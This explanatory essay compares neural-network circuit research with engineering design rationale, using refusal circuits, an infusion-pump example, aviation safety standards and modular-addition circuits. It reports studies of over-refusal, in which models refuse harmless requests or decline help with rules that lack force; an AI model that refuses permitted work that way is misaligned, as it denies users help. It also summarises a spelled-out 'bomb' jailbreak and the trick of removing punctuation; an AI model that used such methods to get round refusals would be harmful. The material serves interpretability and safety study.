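# Mechanism and design rationale: what circuits found in a neural network can say about why it behaves as it does

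## The different things "why" can ask of a trained network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Design rationale, an older idea from engineering, means the recorded reasons for a design, including what a part should achieve, which alternatives the designers rejected and what they assumed. Either can answer the question of why a system behaves as it does. An aircraft's files often contain both kinds of answer, because the people who put a valve in the fuel line knew how it worked and why they wanted it there. A neural network has no such files for its internal parts, because nobody put them there one by one.

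### How a network gets its weights

A neural network is a long calculation. It takes numbers that represent an input, such as a passage of text, and passes them through many layers of simple units to produce other numbers. In a language model, the output is a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Every connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and a large model has billions of weights. The program that runs the calculation is fairly short, and nearly all the difference between a capable model and a useless one is in the values of the weights.

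Training sets those values. At the outset a random-number generator fills in the weights, so the first outputs are noise. The developer has chosen a training objective, a quantity for the training procedure to make as small (or as large) as it can. In pre-training, the long first stage, the usual objective is error in predicting text: if the model gave probability *p* to the token that actually came next, the penalty is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Gradient descent then calculates, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the average penalty, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

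*w* ← *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the average penalty on a batch of text, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. The computer repeats this many times, each time with a fresh batch. The seed is a number that initializes the random-number generator, so it determines the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed generally end with different weights, even if the finished models behave similarly.

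A second stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into something like an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science for policymakers, describes the two main methods used in this stage: further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others.

The developer therefore picks the objective, the data, the learning procedure and the architecture (the layout of layers and units), but not the individual weights. The only reason anyone can give for a single weight's value is that a long series of small steps, each meant to improve the score on a batch of examples, happened to produce it.

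### Features, circuits and interventions

Most single units in a network respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers instead look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent some property of the input or output. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a particular computation.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, the AI company where they work. Given the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which, together with features for "capital", promoted that answer. The researchers found this circuit in a more readable stand-in they had built for part of the model,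 with 30 million features, so it was still a hypothesis about the real model. They tested it by intervention, which means changing or removing internal activity and observing the effect on the output. When they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

That is strong evidence for a Texas step, but it comes from a case where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captures a small fraction of what goes on in the model.

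### Five answers about one refusal

Suppose someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku how to make a bomb, and it declines. "Why did it do that?" could be any of these questions:

1. What computation produced the refusal?
2. What are the components in that computation for?
3. What training produced those components?
4. What did the developers intend?
5. What reason does the model itself give?

The question about the computation has a fairly detailed answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that the word "bomb" activates features about bombs and weapons, which combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those activate features for dangerous requests, then a more general group for harmful requests and refusals. This last group promotes the word "I", which usually begins the model's refusals.

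Saying what a component is *for* takes a further step, which the component's name can make easy to miss. Earlier researchers had found a "refusal direction", a pattern of activity across many units that they could add to bring on refusals or subtract to stop them. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tested whether this pattern represents harm. The researchers took harmless instructions, appended the question of whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". Adding a separate "harmfulness direction" flipped the reply from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction can therefore bring on a refusal without changing the model's answer about harm. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The researchers granted that the name was mainly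 a functional description, and that the direction may just draw out the words that refusals contain. The exchange changed the account of what the direction is for, but not the intervention result.

Lindsey and colleagues make a similar slip when they describe circuits that make the model decline questions about unfamiliar people as "designed to prevent the model from hallucinating", since no one designed these circuits. The phrase might mean that the circuits prevent hallucination, or that training preserved them because they did. Philosophers have separate theories of function for the two readings.

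One kind of answer explains a behavior by how training produced it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns many separate concepts of harm in pre-training, and that post-training combines them into general "harmful request" features that lead to refusal. They base this hypothesis on the finding that a feature set built from pre-training data alone contained very few refusal features. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested a similar idea on OLMo-3, an open model whose makers publish saved copies from successive stages of training. The model's representation of moral content formed during pre-training and survived afterwards, while the direction that controls refusal was largely new in post-training, with only a faint forerunner. The wording of the training examples matters too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained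 on different styles of refusal, and those whose examples gave a rationale with no explicit statement of refusal complied more often with requests that merely sound harmful. A developer could act on that finding without studying the model's circuits.

The intent behind a network's behaviour belongs to the people who trained it. Anthropic trains its models to refuse harmful requests in order to prevent misuse, so refusal as a whole has an intended purpose, but its details may not. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and that by early 2026 the rate had dropped to between 0 and 4%. They leave open whether the companies chose this change or it came about while they were optimising for something else. Transcripts can't settle that question, though someone at the companies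 might be able to.

A "why" question can also be about the reason the model itself gives. Li and colleagues sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models and sorted the refusals. In 70% the model cited harm, illegality or wrongness, in 23% it gave no reason, in 6% it cited its rules, and in 1% it claimed to be unable. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical grounds in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Every model refused most of the prompts, so such a wide gap looks more like a difference in how the models were trained to word refusals than in what caused them.

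Arithmetic allows a cleaner check on such self-reports. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. But in the circuit they had traced, one pathway estimates the sum while another determines its last digit. They point out that the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a separate process.

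What a model writes about its reasons can affect what it does. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) showed that this text influences whether they refuse a request. Holding the chain of thought fixed made the model's choice between refusing and complying vary much less. In models trained to imitate a stronger one, small differences in the chain's opening sentence could determine the choice. The written reasoning in these cases is part of the computation, though it may still describe the rest of the computation poorly.

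### When one answer holds and another fails

The differences between the five answers matter because one can be true while another is false. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports cases where the model refused harmless requests even though it had internally classed them as harmless. An explanation that described the strong refusal signal in the computation would be true, but it would be false for the model or a developer to say that the model refused because the request was harmful.

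In a disguised version of the bomb request, Lindsey and colleagues had the model spell out "bomb" from the initials of other words and then explain how to make one. The model began to comply, but broke off at the next sentence, saying that going on would be unethical and potentially illegal. That reason applied equally to the previous sentence, so it doesn't explain why the model stopped when it did. The internal evidence suggests that starting a new sentence allowed the model to refuse. The trick worked somewhat better when the researchers told the model to use no punctuation. When they artificially switched on a "make a bomb" feature at the moment the model had spelled the word, it could refuse at once.

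*Blind Refusal* (Pattison et al., 2026) found a mismatch on a larger scale. Eighteen model configurations refused 75.4% of requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or otherwise without proper force. In most cases (57.5%), the models engaged with the reason the rule should not bind but still declined to help. The considerations in the text favoured helping, so they leave the cause of the refusal unexplained.

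A "why" question can also have no answer in the network's circuits because something outside the network produced the behavior. In 2% of the exchanges that Li and colleagues collected, a safety filter blocked the request and the model's own reply never arrived. The filter's purpose is clear enough, but a search for a refusal circuit inside the model could find nothing, because the network is only one part of the product that people use.

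### "Grown more than they are built"

Developers often explain the lack of a design record by comparing training to gardening. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, and the plant's exact shape follows from these in ways the gardener can't predict. Amodei says developers likewise set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms emerge. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) makes much the same point: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

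This seems right about circuits. No engineer at Anthropic chose to route bomb requests through one group of features rather than another, so no one rejected an alternative or wrote down an assumption. But it is too simple about behaviour, which developers control more than most gardeners control a plant, and OpenAI's sentence is the more misleading of the two. Refusing dangerous requests is a specific behaviour, and developers deliberately train for it. Lindsey and colleagues mention that Anthropic's fine-tuning even gave Claude 3.5 Haiku its habit of opening refusals with "I apologize". Developers also filter the training data, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* they typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets the specifications they want.

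Design can also shape a network's internal mechanisms. In the same piece of work, OpenAI trained small language models under a rule that kept the vast majority of weights at zero, in the hope that fewer connections would mean simpler circuits. One task was to close a string of Python code with the same kind of quotation mark that had opened it. The researchers found a circuit for this with two neurons and a handful of other channels. The circuit could still do the task when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they removed the circuit's few connections. At a given model size, more zeros mean less capability, and these models are far smaller than commercial ones. But the work shows that developers can choose what *kind* of mechanism a network will have, even though they didn't choose this particular circuit. So "grown" fits the circuit itself but is a rather poor description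 of the training set-up and the target behaviour.

### What a safety argument has to show

Whether any of this matters for safety depends on what someone is trying to establish. In several industries, the standard way to argue that a system is safe is a safety case. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The argument has to connect the evidence to a precise claim about what "safe" means. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and AI companies have recently begun to write it into their safety policies.

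In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise safety cases for advanced AI for mostly arguing that a finished model is safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes stay in the air. On that view, a safety argument needs the reasons behind a design as well as the test results. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) doubt that AI developers can supply those reasons in the traditional way. A model's capabilities are discovered after training, and no prior specification fully describes them, so arguments that trace each component back to a requirement can't fully apply.

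Of the five answers, circuit research clearly bears on the one about computation. If a safety argument also needs intent, more and better circuits won't provide it, and we would have to hope that an explanation based on the training objective and the data could serve the same purpose.

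## Design rationale and its use in safety traceability

Engineers have recorded design intent in various notations for more than fifty years, and safety engineers need it for a few specific jobs. Knowing what engineers use it for helps us judge whether an account of training could serve the same purpose.

A design rationale consists of the intent, the rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them, and the assumptions. The assumptions are whatever must be true of the rest of the system, its users and its surroundings for a part to achieve its intent.

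### An infusion pump

Consider an invented example. An infusion pump pushes a drug solution into a patient's vein at a rate that a nurse sets, and the software of this pump contains one safety rule:

`if rate_ml_per_hour > 125: sound_alarm()`

Anyone who reads the code can see that at 126 ml/h the pump sounds an alarm and keeps pumping, and a tester could confirm this in a minute. Suppose the designers wanted to warn the nurse whenever a patient was getting more than 125 mg of the drug per hour, the most that doctors consider safe. They assumed that the hospital pharmacy would always supply the drug at 1 mg/ml, so that 125 ml of fluid would contain 125 mg. They considered making the pump stop at the limit but decided against it, because patients on this drug can collapse if the supply suddenly ends. They also considered asking the nurse to type in the concentration, but the pharmacy stocked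 only one, and a typing mistake seemed the bigger risk.

The code contains none of this, which matters as soon as something changes. The dose depends on the concentration as well as the flow:

dose (mg/h) = concentration (mg/ml) × flow (ml/h)

An alarm at 125 ml/h therefore marks a dose of 125 mg/h only while the concentration is 1 mg/ml. If the pharmacy switches to 2 mg/ml, the threshold should drop to 62.5 ml/h. If it stays at 125 ml/h, any rate between the two is an overdose without an alarm, and the dose can reach 250 mg/h. The software is unchanged and still passes every test it passed before. At 0.5 mg/ml, the alarm sounds at half the safe dose, and nurses may learn to ignore it.

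An engineer who joins the company after a near miss might well try to fix the pump by replacing the alarm with a hard stop at the limit, which would bring back the danger that the first designers chose the alarm to avoid.

An accident in 1993 had much the same structure as the change of concentration. An Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw, its braking systems engaged late, it ran off the end, and two people died. Lecture slides from MIT CSAIL (2018) reduce the problem to three statements, which simplify the aircraft's actual logic. The requirement was that a braking system should be disabled exactly when the aircraft is airborne. The software's specification (the written statement of how it should behave) was to disable the system exactly when the wheels sent no pulses, meaning that they weren't turning, and the software met that specification throughout. The two rules agree only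 on the assumption that an aircraft is airborne exactly when its wheels aren't turning, but wheels can slide without turning on a flooded runway.

### From issue networks to intent specifications

Recording reasons systematically goes back to work on planning. In 1970 Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems, in which a group files its discussion of a problem as issues (questions to settle), positions (possible answers) and arguments for or against each position. Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991), in *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, credit Rittel as the first to advocate systematically documenting design rationale. Rittel held that design problems are open-ended and controversial. No objective test shows when a group has stated the problem fully or settled a disagreement, so people eventually have to decide to stop, which Rittel regarded as a judgemental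 and political act. This is a good reason to keep the rejected answers on file with the selected ones, since a record of only the selected answers would make the outcome look inevitable.

*Questions, Options, and Criteria* (MacLean, Young and colleagues, 1991) introduced a notation that gives the comparison more structure. A designer writes down a question, the options that would answer it, and the criteria for choosing among them, then marks which options do well or badly on each criterion. For the pump, the question might be what should happen at the dose limit, with an alarm and a hard stop as the options. One criterion is that the patient should never lose the drug suddenly, which favours the alarm. Another is that an overdose should end even if no nurse is nearby, which favours the stop. Laid out like this, the choice of an alarm shows how the designers ranked the two dangers, and a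 hospital with fewer nurses at night could see why it might want to rank them differently. MacLean and colleagues intended the notation to help people reason about the consequences of a change and to carry information from the original designers to later maintainers.

Both notations are built around disagreement, and I suspect that is a weakness for safety.

A record of arguments will tend to include alarms and hard stops, because people argue about them. The assumption that later caused the harm, that the drug came at 1 mg/ml, might never have been raised as an issue, because nobody at the pump company disputed it. Designers can't solve this by recording everything, either. Fischer and colleagues consider a complete account of the reasoning undesirable because it would take too many resources away from the design work.

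Intent specifications, which Leveson (2000), in *Intent Specifications*, set out for safety-critical systems, give assumptions a place of their own. A specification of this kind has seven levels:

- Level 0: the project's management plans.
- Level 1: the system's purpose, including its goals, hazards, constraints and assumptions about the environment.
- Level 2: the principles on which the design depends, such as physical laws and control logic.
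- Level 3: the behaviour of each component, described from the outside.
- Level 4: the detailed design.
- Level 5: the code and hardware.
- Level 6: operation, including manuals, audits and error reports.

Ordinary specifications also move from *what* to *how* as they become more detailed, but here each level includes the reasons for the level below it, with links in both directions. For the pump, an engineer who wondered why the code contains the number 125 could follow a link up to the rule that the alarm sounds above 125 ml/h. From there, further links would lead to the calculation that converts a dose into a flow at 1 mg/ml and to the hazard of an overdose.

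*An Intent Specifications Model for a Robotic Software Control System* (Navarro, Lundqvist and Leveson) works through a real case, a mobile robot for waterproofing the roughly 17,000 heat-resistant tiles on the underside of the Space Shuttle. One hazard was that the robot's base could become unstable, which led to two constraints: the arm must move only when the stabilising legs are down, and the legs must stay down until the arm is fully stowed. Links connect each constraint to the design features that enforce it. The specification also has short notes headed "Intent". One explains that the robot defaults to control by a human operator after starting up or recovering from a shutdown because only a person can judge whether the hangar floor is clear or whether the recovery has fully worked. Without this note, a later engineer could easily mistake the default for an inconvenience and switch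 it to computer control.

Leveson's later chapter *Integrating Safety into System Engineering* gives examples of such notes for numerical requirements. Its main example is TCAS, which warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. One requirement is that TCAS must protect aircraft approaching each other at up to 1,200 knots horizontally and 10,000 feet per minute vertically. The recorded assumption is that a commercial aircraft flies at up to 600 knots and climbs or descends at up to 5,000 feet per minute, so two of them can close at double those speeds. Another requirement covers traffic of up to 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile. It is based on a forecast that traffic might reach that density by 1990 and would go no higher in the next 20 years, so anyone reading it after about 2010 would know to check the density again. Leveson warns that when nobody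 records such assumptions, numbers become "gospel" and people are afraid to change them.

### What the code leaves open

If the notes are missing, an engineer can try to work out the reasons from the finished product. Software maintainers' standard terms for this come from a 1990 taxonomy by Elliot Chikofsky and James Cross, reproduced in *Reengineering & Reverse Engineering Terminology* by the IEEE-CS Technical Council on Software Engineering. Reverse engineering means identifying a system's components and their relationships, and describing the system in another form or at a higher level of abstraction. Circuit research fits that definition fairly well. Design recovery is reverse engineering in which the analyst also uses knowledge of the field, information from outside the system, and deduction or "fuzzy reasoning". Georgia Tech's *Reverse Engineering and Design Recovery* lists recovering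 lost information and detecting side effects among the goals of reverse engineering.

The need for outside information is built into the definition, and the pump shows why. Several different rationales would produce exactly the same line of code, and they call for different responses when the concentration doubles:

| Why the alarm is at 125 ml/h | What to do at 2 mg/ml |
|---|---|
| More than 125 mg/h of the drug is dangerous, and the drug comes at 1 mg/ml | Lower the threshold to 62.5 ml/h |
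| More than 125 ml/h of any fluid is too much for these patients | Leave it at 125 ml/h |
| The pump's motor becomes inaccurate above 125 ml/h | Leave it until someone replaces the motor |

Testing the pump alone cannot distinguish the first two rows, because the pump behaves identically under both. A pharmacist could probably distinguish them in a few minutes by looking up the drug. This is design recovery, and it would work well here. But the pharmacist would have found a good reason for the threshold, which may not be the designers' reason. Lecture notes from the University of Washington make the same point about software: the designs that analysts recover may not be the original ones, "even if there were any explicit ones".

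The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that better notes alone would not solve the problem. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, with the code and documents as by-products. Someone who has the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the world, justify its design, and see how best to change the program to meet a new demand. Naur believed that this ability depends on recognising similarities between situations, which, like recognising a face, cannot be reduced to written rules.

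Naur's main evidence came from a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different machine. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation, much written discussion of the design and access to the first group. But in several major cases it proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length and would have spoiled the compiler's structure. The first group spotted these cases at once and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the first group's help. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but additions of many kinds had made it useless. Naur concluded that rebuilding a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible", and that a new team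 would usually do better to start again.

Naur's evidence is thin for such a strong conclusion: this case and one other, a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines whose installers diagnosed faults from their own knowledge and the annotated code. He also allows that a new team might arrive at a theory of an old program, but warns that their theory may differ from the original and fit the code badly. That weaker claim seems right, and it is still a problem for anyone who wants the designers' actual reasons. However, the compiler's problem was that it lost simplicity and power, while a safety engineer may need much less than the whole theory. For example, one recorded sentence about the drug's concentration would have prevented the pump's silent overdose if someone had read it.

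### Writing the reasons afterwards

A design rationale can describe an idealised process instead of recording how the design was actually made. Parnas and Clements (1986), in *A Rational Design Process*, accept that no one has ever derived a software system from its requirements in an orderly way. Customers don't know exactly what they want, important facts emerge only during the work, people make mistakes, and designers bring in favourite ideas or reuse software from other projects to save money. They advise teams to "fake it", in the words of the paper's subtitle, by writing the documents they would have produced in the ideal order and correcting them whenever the design changes, as though the new version had been the plan all along.

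A rationale written this way could contain invented reasons. Parnas and Clements compare it to mathematics, where a first proof is often tortuous and mathematicians publish a cleaner one, because readers care whether the theorem is true and have little interest in how someone found it. A maintainer likewise wants to understand the program, and a history of every wrong turn would mostly get in the way. The comparison works for the part of a rationale that anyone can check. If the document gives a dose limit of 125 mg/h and a concentration of 1 mg/ml, a reader can confirm that 125 ml/h follows, regardless of when the author wrote it down.

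It works less well for the reasons behind a choice, and Parnas and Clements seem to recognise this. They depart from their own ideal in one respect, by recording every alternative they considered and rejected, with the reasons for considering it and for dropping it. The designers can write up these facts late and in a tidy order, but someone who wasn't there can't deduce them from the finished program. Parnas and Clements also tell designers to mark where information is missing and to carry on as if it might change. So they fake only the order of events, which is quite different from inventing a rejected alternative to make the documents look thorough.

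They also disagree with Naur about what documents can achieve. Their evidence is the requirements document they wrote in this way for the software of the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft. Years after the software entered service, its testers still used the document to choose their tests, and others used it to work out what a change could affect. This too is a single case, and it concerns requirements more than the reasons behind them, but it shows that people who didn't write a document can rely on it for the kind of work that safety depends on. Naur's compiler shows that people can also misunderstand a design despite having good documents. Both outcomes are plausible, and together they suggest writing the reasons down while keeping someone around who knows them.

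Parnas and Clements also warn of what they call myopia. People who finish the documentation late in a project have worked with the system for so long that they take its major decisions for granted, and they write down the small details they fear they will forget. They would probably omit a fact like the concentration of the drug in the pump.

### What engineers use the reasons for

Traceability means documented two-way links between hazards and requirements and the design elements and tests that address them. In civil aviation, most of the practice comes from DO-178C, the standard that developers usually follow to get airborne software approved. They have to link system requirements to software requirements, software requirements to code, and requirements to tests. Some software requirements come from a design decision rather than a higher-level requirement. DO-178C calls these derived requirements,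 and developers have to explain why each one exists and pass it to the people assessing safety.

A traceability link records only that one item depends on another, and the rationale explains why. Engineers use the rationale in at least four kinds of work.

**Validating requirements.** Verification checks that a system meets its requirements, while validation checks that they were the right requirements. The pump at 2 mg/ml passes verification but fails validation. An engineer can notice the failure only by comparing the 125 ml/h rule with the designers' aim, which was to limit the dose. Lynx's web page *Overarching Properties* describes DO-178C as strong on showing that software meets its requirements but light on how to define good ones. Lynx sells aircraft software and so has a commercial interest, but the criticism is common.

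It is also part of the background to the Overarching Properties, which an international working group developed as a more flexible basis for approving aircraft systems. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains the three properties. Slides from NASA (2022) define intent as "the defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior". Correctness means that the implementation does what the defined intended behaviour requires under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the implementation not required by the defined intended behaviour has no unacceptable impact. Lynx presents the properties as a distillation of DO-178C's 71 objectives. Holloway cautions that the 2019 document is not official guidance.

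"Intent" has a narrower meaning here than in a design rationale. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, stress that the three labels have no meaning beyond the full statements they stand for. A developer establishes Intent by showing that what the team wrote down matches what people want. The pump has Intent at 1 mg/ml but not at 2 mg/ml, although it has Correctness at both concentrations.

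Tracing each part of the code back to the requirement it serves helps engineers find unintended functions. Suppose the pump also has a routine that mutes the alarm for ten minutes and traces to no requirement. Perhaps technicians need it for calibration and someone forgot to write that down, or perhaps it is left over from an earlier model. The code looks the same in both cases, but the right response is to add a requirement in the first and delete the routine in the second. Under DO-178C, developers also measure which parts of the code their requirements-based tests exercise, and they must account for any parts the tests miss. Innocuity is more permissive because it allows an unneeded part to stay if its effects are acceptable.

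Engineers who don't know why a part exists often leave it alone. Navarro and colleagues report that people have kept obsolete functions in a design for fear of reversing some important decision, and that this has led to accidents.

Engineers can follow the links to see what else a proposed change might affect, and use the rationale to judge whether the effect matters. The designers of the tile robot assumed that its motor controller could stop the robot within 0.2 seconds of a command, and they linked that assumption to the rules for an emergency stop. An engineer who wanted to fit a slower controller could follow the link to those rules. *Semantic Decoupling* (Navarro, Leveson and Lundqvist) used tables of such links on the same robot to estimate how sensitive a design is to changes in its requirements, so that designers can reduce the impact before the changes arrive. Records of rejected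 alternatives also help, because a proposed change is often an idea that someone has already rejected, such as the hard stop on the pump.

**Monitoring assumptions.** Leveson observes in her chapter that accidents frequently happen because a change in the system or its surroundings has broken an assumption of the original hazard analysis, making a safe design unsafe. If the assumptions are recorded, operators can check whether they still hold. For example, TCAS lets pilots switch off its instructions to climb or descend while keeping the display of nearby traffic. The designers assumed that pilots would do this on final approach to parallel runways, where aircraft fly close together on purpose and TCAS would otherwise call for evasive action. Because pilots might come to use the setting at other times, the specification links that assumption to a procedure for auditing it. For the pump, the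 equivalent would be an instruction to the pharmacy to call the engineering department before ordering a new concentration.

These jobs draw on different parts of the rationale. Validation depends mostly on intent, while monitoring depends mostly on assumptions. Judging a change can require all three parts. A substitute for design intent could therefore succeed at one job and fail at another, so whether training records can fill these roles has to be assessed separately for each job.

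### Rules for components that learn

Regulators and standards bodies have had to decide what to require when a component gets its behaviour from training. Developers usually trace each requirement down to the lines of code that meet it, but in a neural network this tracing stops at the weights. Measuring which code the tests exercise doesn't help much either, because nearly every input uses nearly all of an ordinary network's weights. A handful of tests would "cover" the whole network and reveal very little about unintended functions.

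EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, responded with an approach it calls learning assurance. It shifts the effort to what developers do choose and can document: the data requirements, the type of model and learning algorithm, the conduct of the training, and evidence that the trained model works on inputs it hasn't seen. EASA set this out in a series of concept papers, with a second issue in March 2024, and put a formal regulatory proposal out for comment in November 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been working on a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE), which was still a draft in 2025. For road vehicles, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", which ranks below a full international standard. Carmakers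 following it derive safety requirements for the AI component and its data sets, and build an argument that the component meets them.

In all of these, traceability reaches the boundary of the trained component and then moves to the data and the training process. That may be enough for monitoring assumptions. If developers trained a camera system only on daylight images, they can record that as an assumption, and the car can hand back control at dusk. Traceability of this kind is much weaker for unintended functions, because developers can't tell from a data requirement what else the network learned. Daw and Holloway recommend the Overarching Properties for new technologies whose certification standards are still evolving, and learned components seem to qualify. But to show Innocuity for the inside of a network, a developer would first have to identify which parts the intended behaviour doesn't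 require.

The European Union's AI Act goes further than most rules by explicitly requiring reasons for design choices. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must prepare technical documentation before putting the system on the market. The European Commission's *Annex 4* requires this documentation to include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", including assumptions about the people on whom the system is meant to be used. It must also cover what the system is designed to optimise for and any trade-offs in the technical solutions the provider adopted to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

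Two parts of a design rationale appear in the annex almost word for word. Rejected alternatives appear only indirectly, through the trade-offs, so a provider could apparently comply without listing the designs it turned down. The annex also refers to "the relevance of the different parameters". In machine learning, "parameters" usually means weights, but the drafters more likely meant the factors a system takes into account, since no provider could explain the relevance of billions of weights one at a time.

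These duties were originally due to apply to high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing that date to 2 December 2027. Compliance Kit's *Technical documentation (Annex IV)*, a guide for companies, described the proposal as still under negotiation between the EU's institutions.

A separate annex, Annex XI, applies to general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots, whose providers have had documentation duties since August 2025. It requires them to give the rationale and assumptions behind the key design choices in the model and its training process, and to state what the model is designed to optimise for. A developer can supply all of this from its own records of the objective, the data and the architecture. The developer did not choose the circuits that carry out a refusal, so it could complete the annex truthfully without mentioning them.

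## Mechanism: what finding a circuit establishes

Anyone who reads the infusion pump's one line of code can see how its alarm works. Finding out how a neural network produces a behavior can take a whole research project, and the explanation may still be wrong.

A mechanistic explanation explains what something does by describing its parts, their activities and how they fit together. Philosophers of science often start from *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver. The paper defines mechanisms as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce changes from a starting condition to a finishing one. In a heart, the entities are chambers and valves. The chambers contract and the valves open in an order that moves blood one way. In a network, the entities are features or larger components, which raise or lower one another's activity,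 and the weights determine how they connect. The process starts with an input and finishes with an output. The definition does not require a designer or a purpose, so it applies to trained networks as well as to hearts.

Anyone who claims to have found a circuit needs evidence that its parts exist, that each part does what the explanation requires, and that together they are enough to produce the behaviour. So far, the best evidence of this kind comes from very small networks.

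### Addition on a circle

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number *p*. A clock does this with *p* = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind most language models) to do this with *p* = 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, as it would if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it started getting nearly all the other pairs right too.

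Memorising can't produce correct answers to unseen pairs, so the network must have learned a method. Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's weights and internal activity. The network places each number *a* on a circle, at the angle 2π*ka*/*p*. The whole number *k*, called the frequency, determines how many times the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 wind around the circle. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles. Subtracting *p* from the sum changes the angle by a whole number of turns, so the sum and its remainder land on the same point.

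The network holds the cosine and sine of each angle, not the angle itself, so it has to combine them using identities from school trigonometry. With *w* short for 2π*k*/*p*, these are:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives every candidate answer *c* a score:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

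A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. Among the candidates, that happens only when *c* is the right answer.

This is small enough to do by hand with *p* = 7, *a* = 5, *b* = 4 and *k* = 1. The sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2. One step around the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°, which puts 5 at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. For 5, the cosine is −0.223 and the sine is −0.975. For 4, they are −0.901 and −0.434. Combining them gives:

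cos(9*w*) ≈ (−0.223)(−0.901) − (−0.975)(−0.434) ≈ 0.201 − 0.423 ≈ −0.22

sin(9*w*) ≈ (−0.975)(−0.901) + (−0.223)(−0.434) ≈ 0.878 + 0.097 ≈ 0.975

These are the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is where 2 sits on the circle. The scores are:

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

In the small example, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the best wrong answer. With *p* = 113 and one frequency, the margin would be tiny, because some wrong answer always scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. The network widens the margin by adding up the scores from several frequencies. The right answer scores 1 at every frequency, while a wrong answer that scores close to 1 at one frequency usually scores much lower at another. Adding the scores for *k* = 2 in the small example gives the right answer 2.00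 and the best wrong answer only 0.40. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

The explanation needed testing because the network might reach the same right answers by a different method. Some of the evidence is observational. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six are at all strong in the network's first representation of the numbers, and later parts use only five of those. A weighted sum of cosines at those five frequencies accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's output scores.

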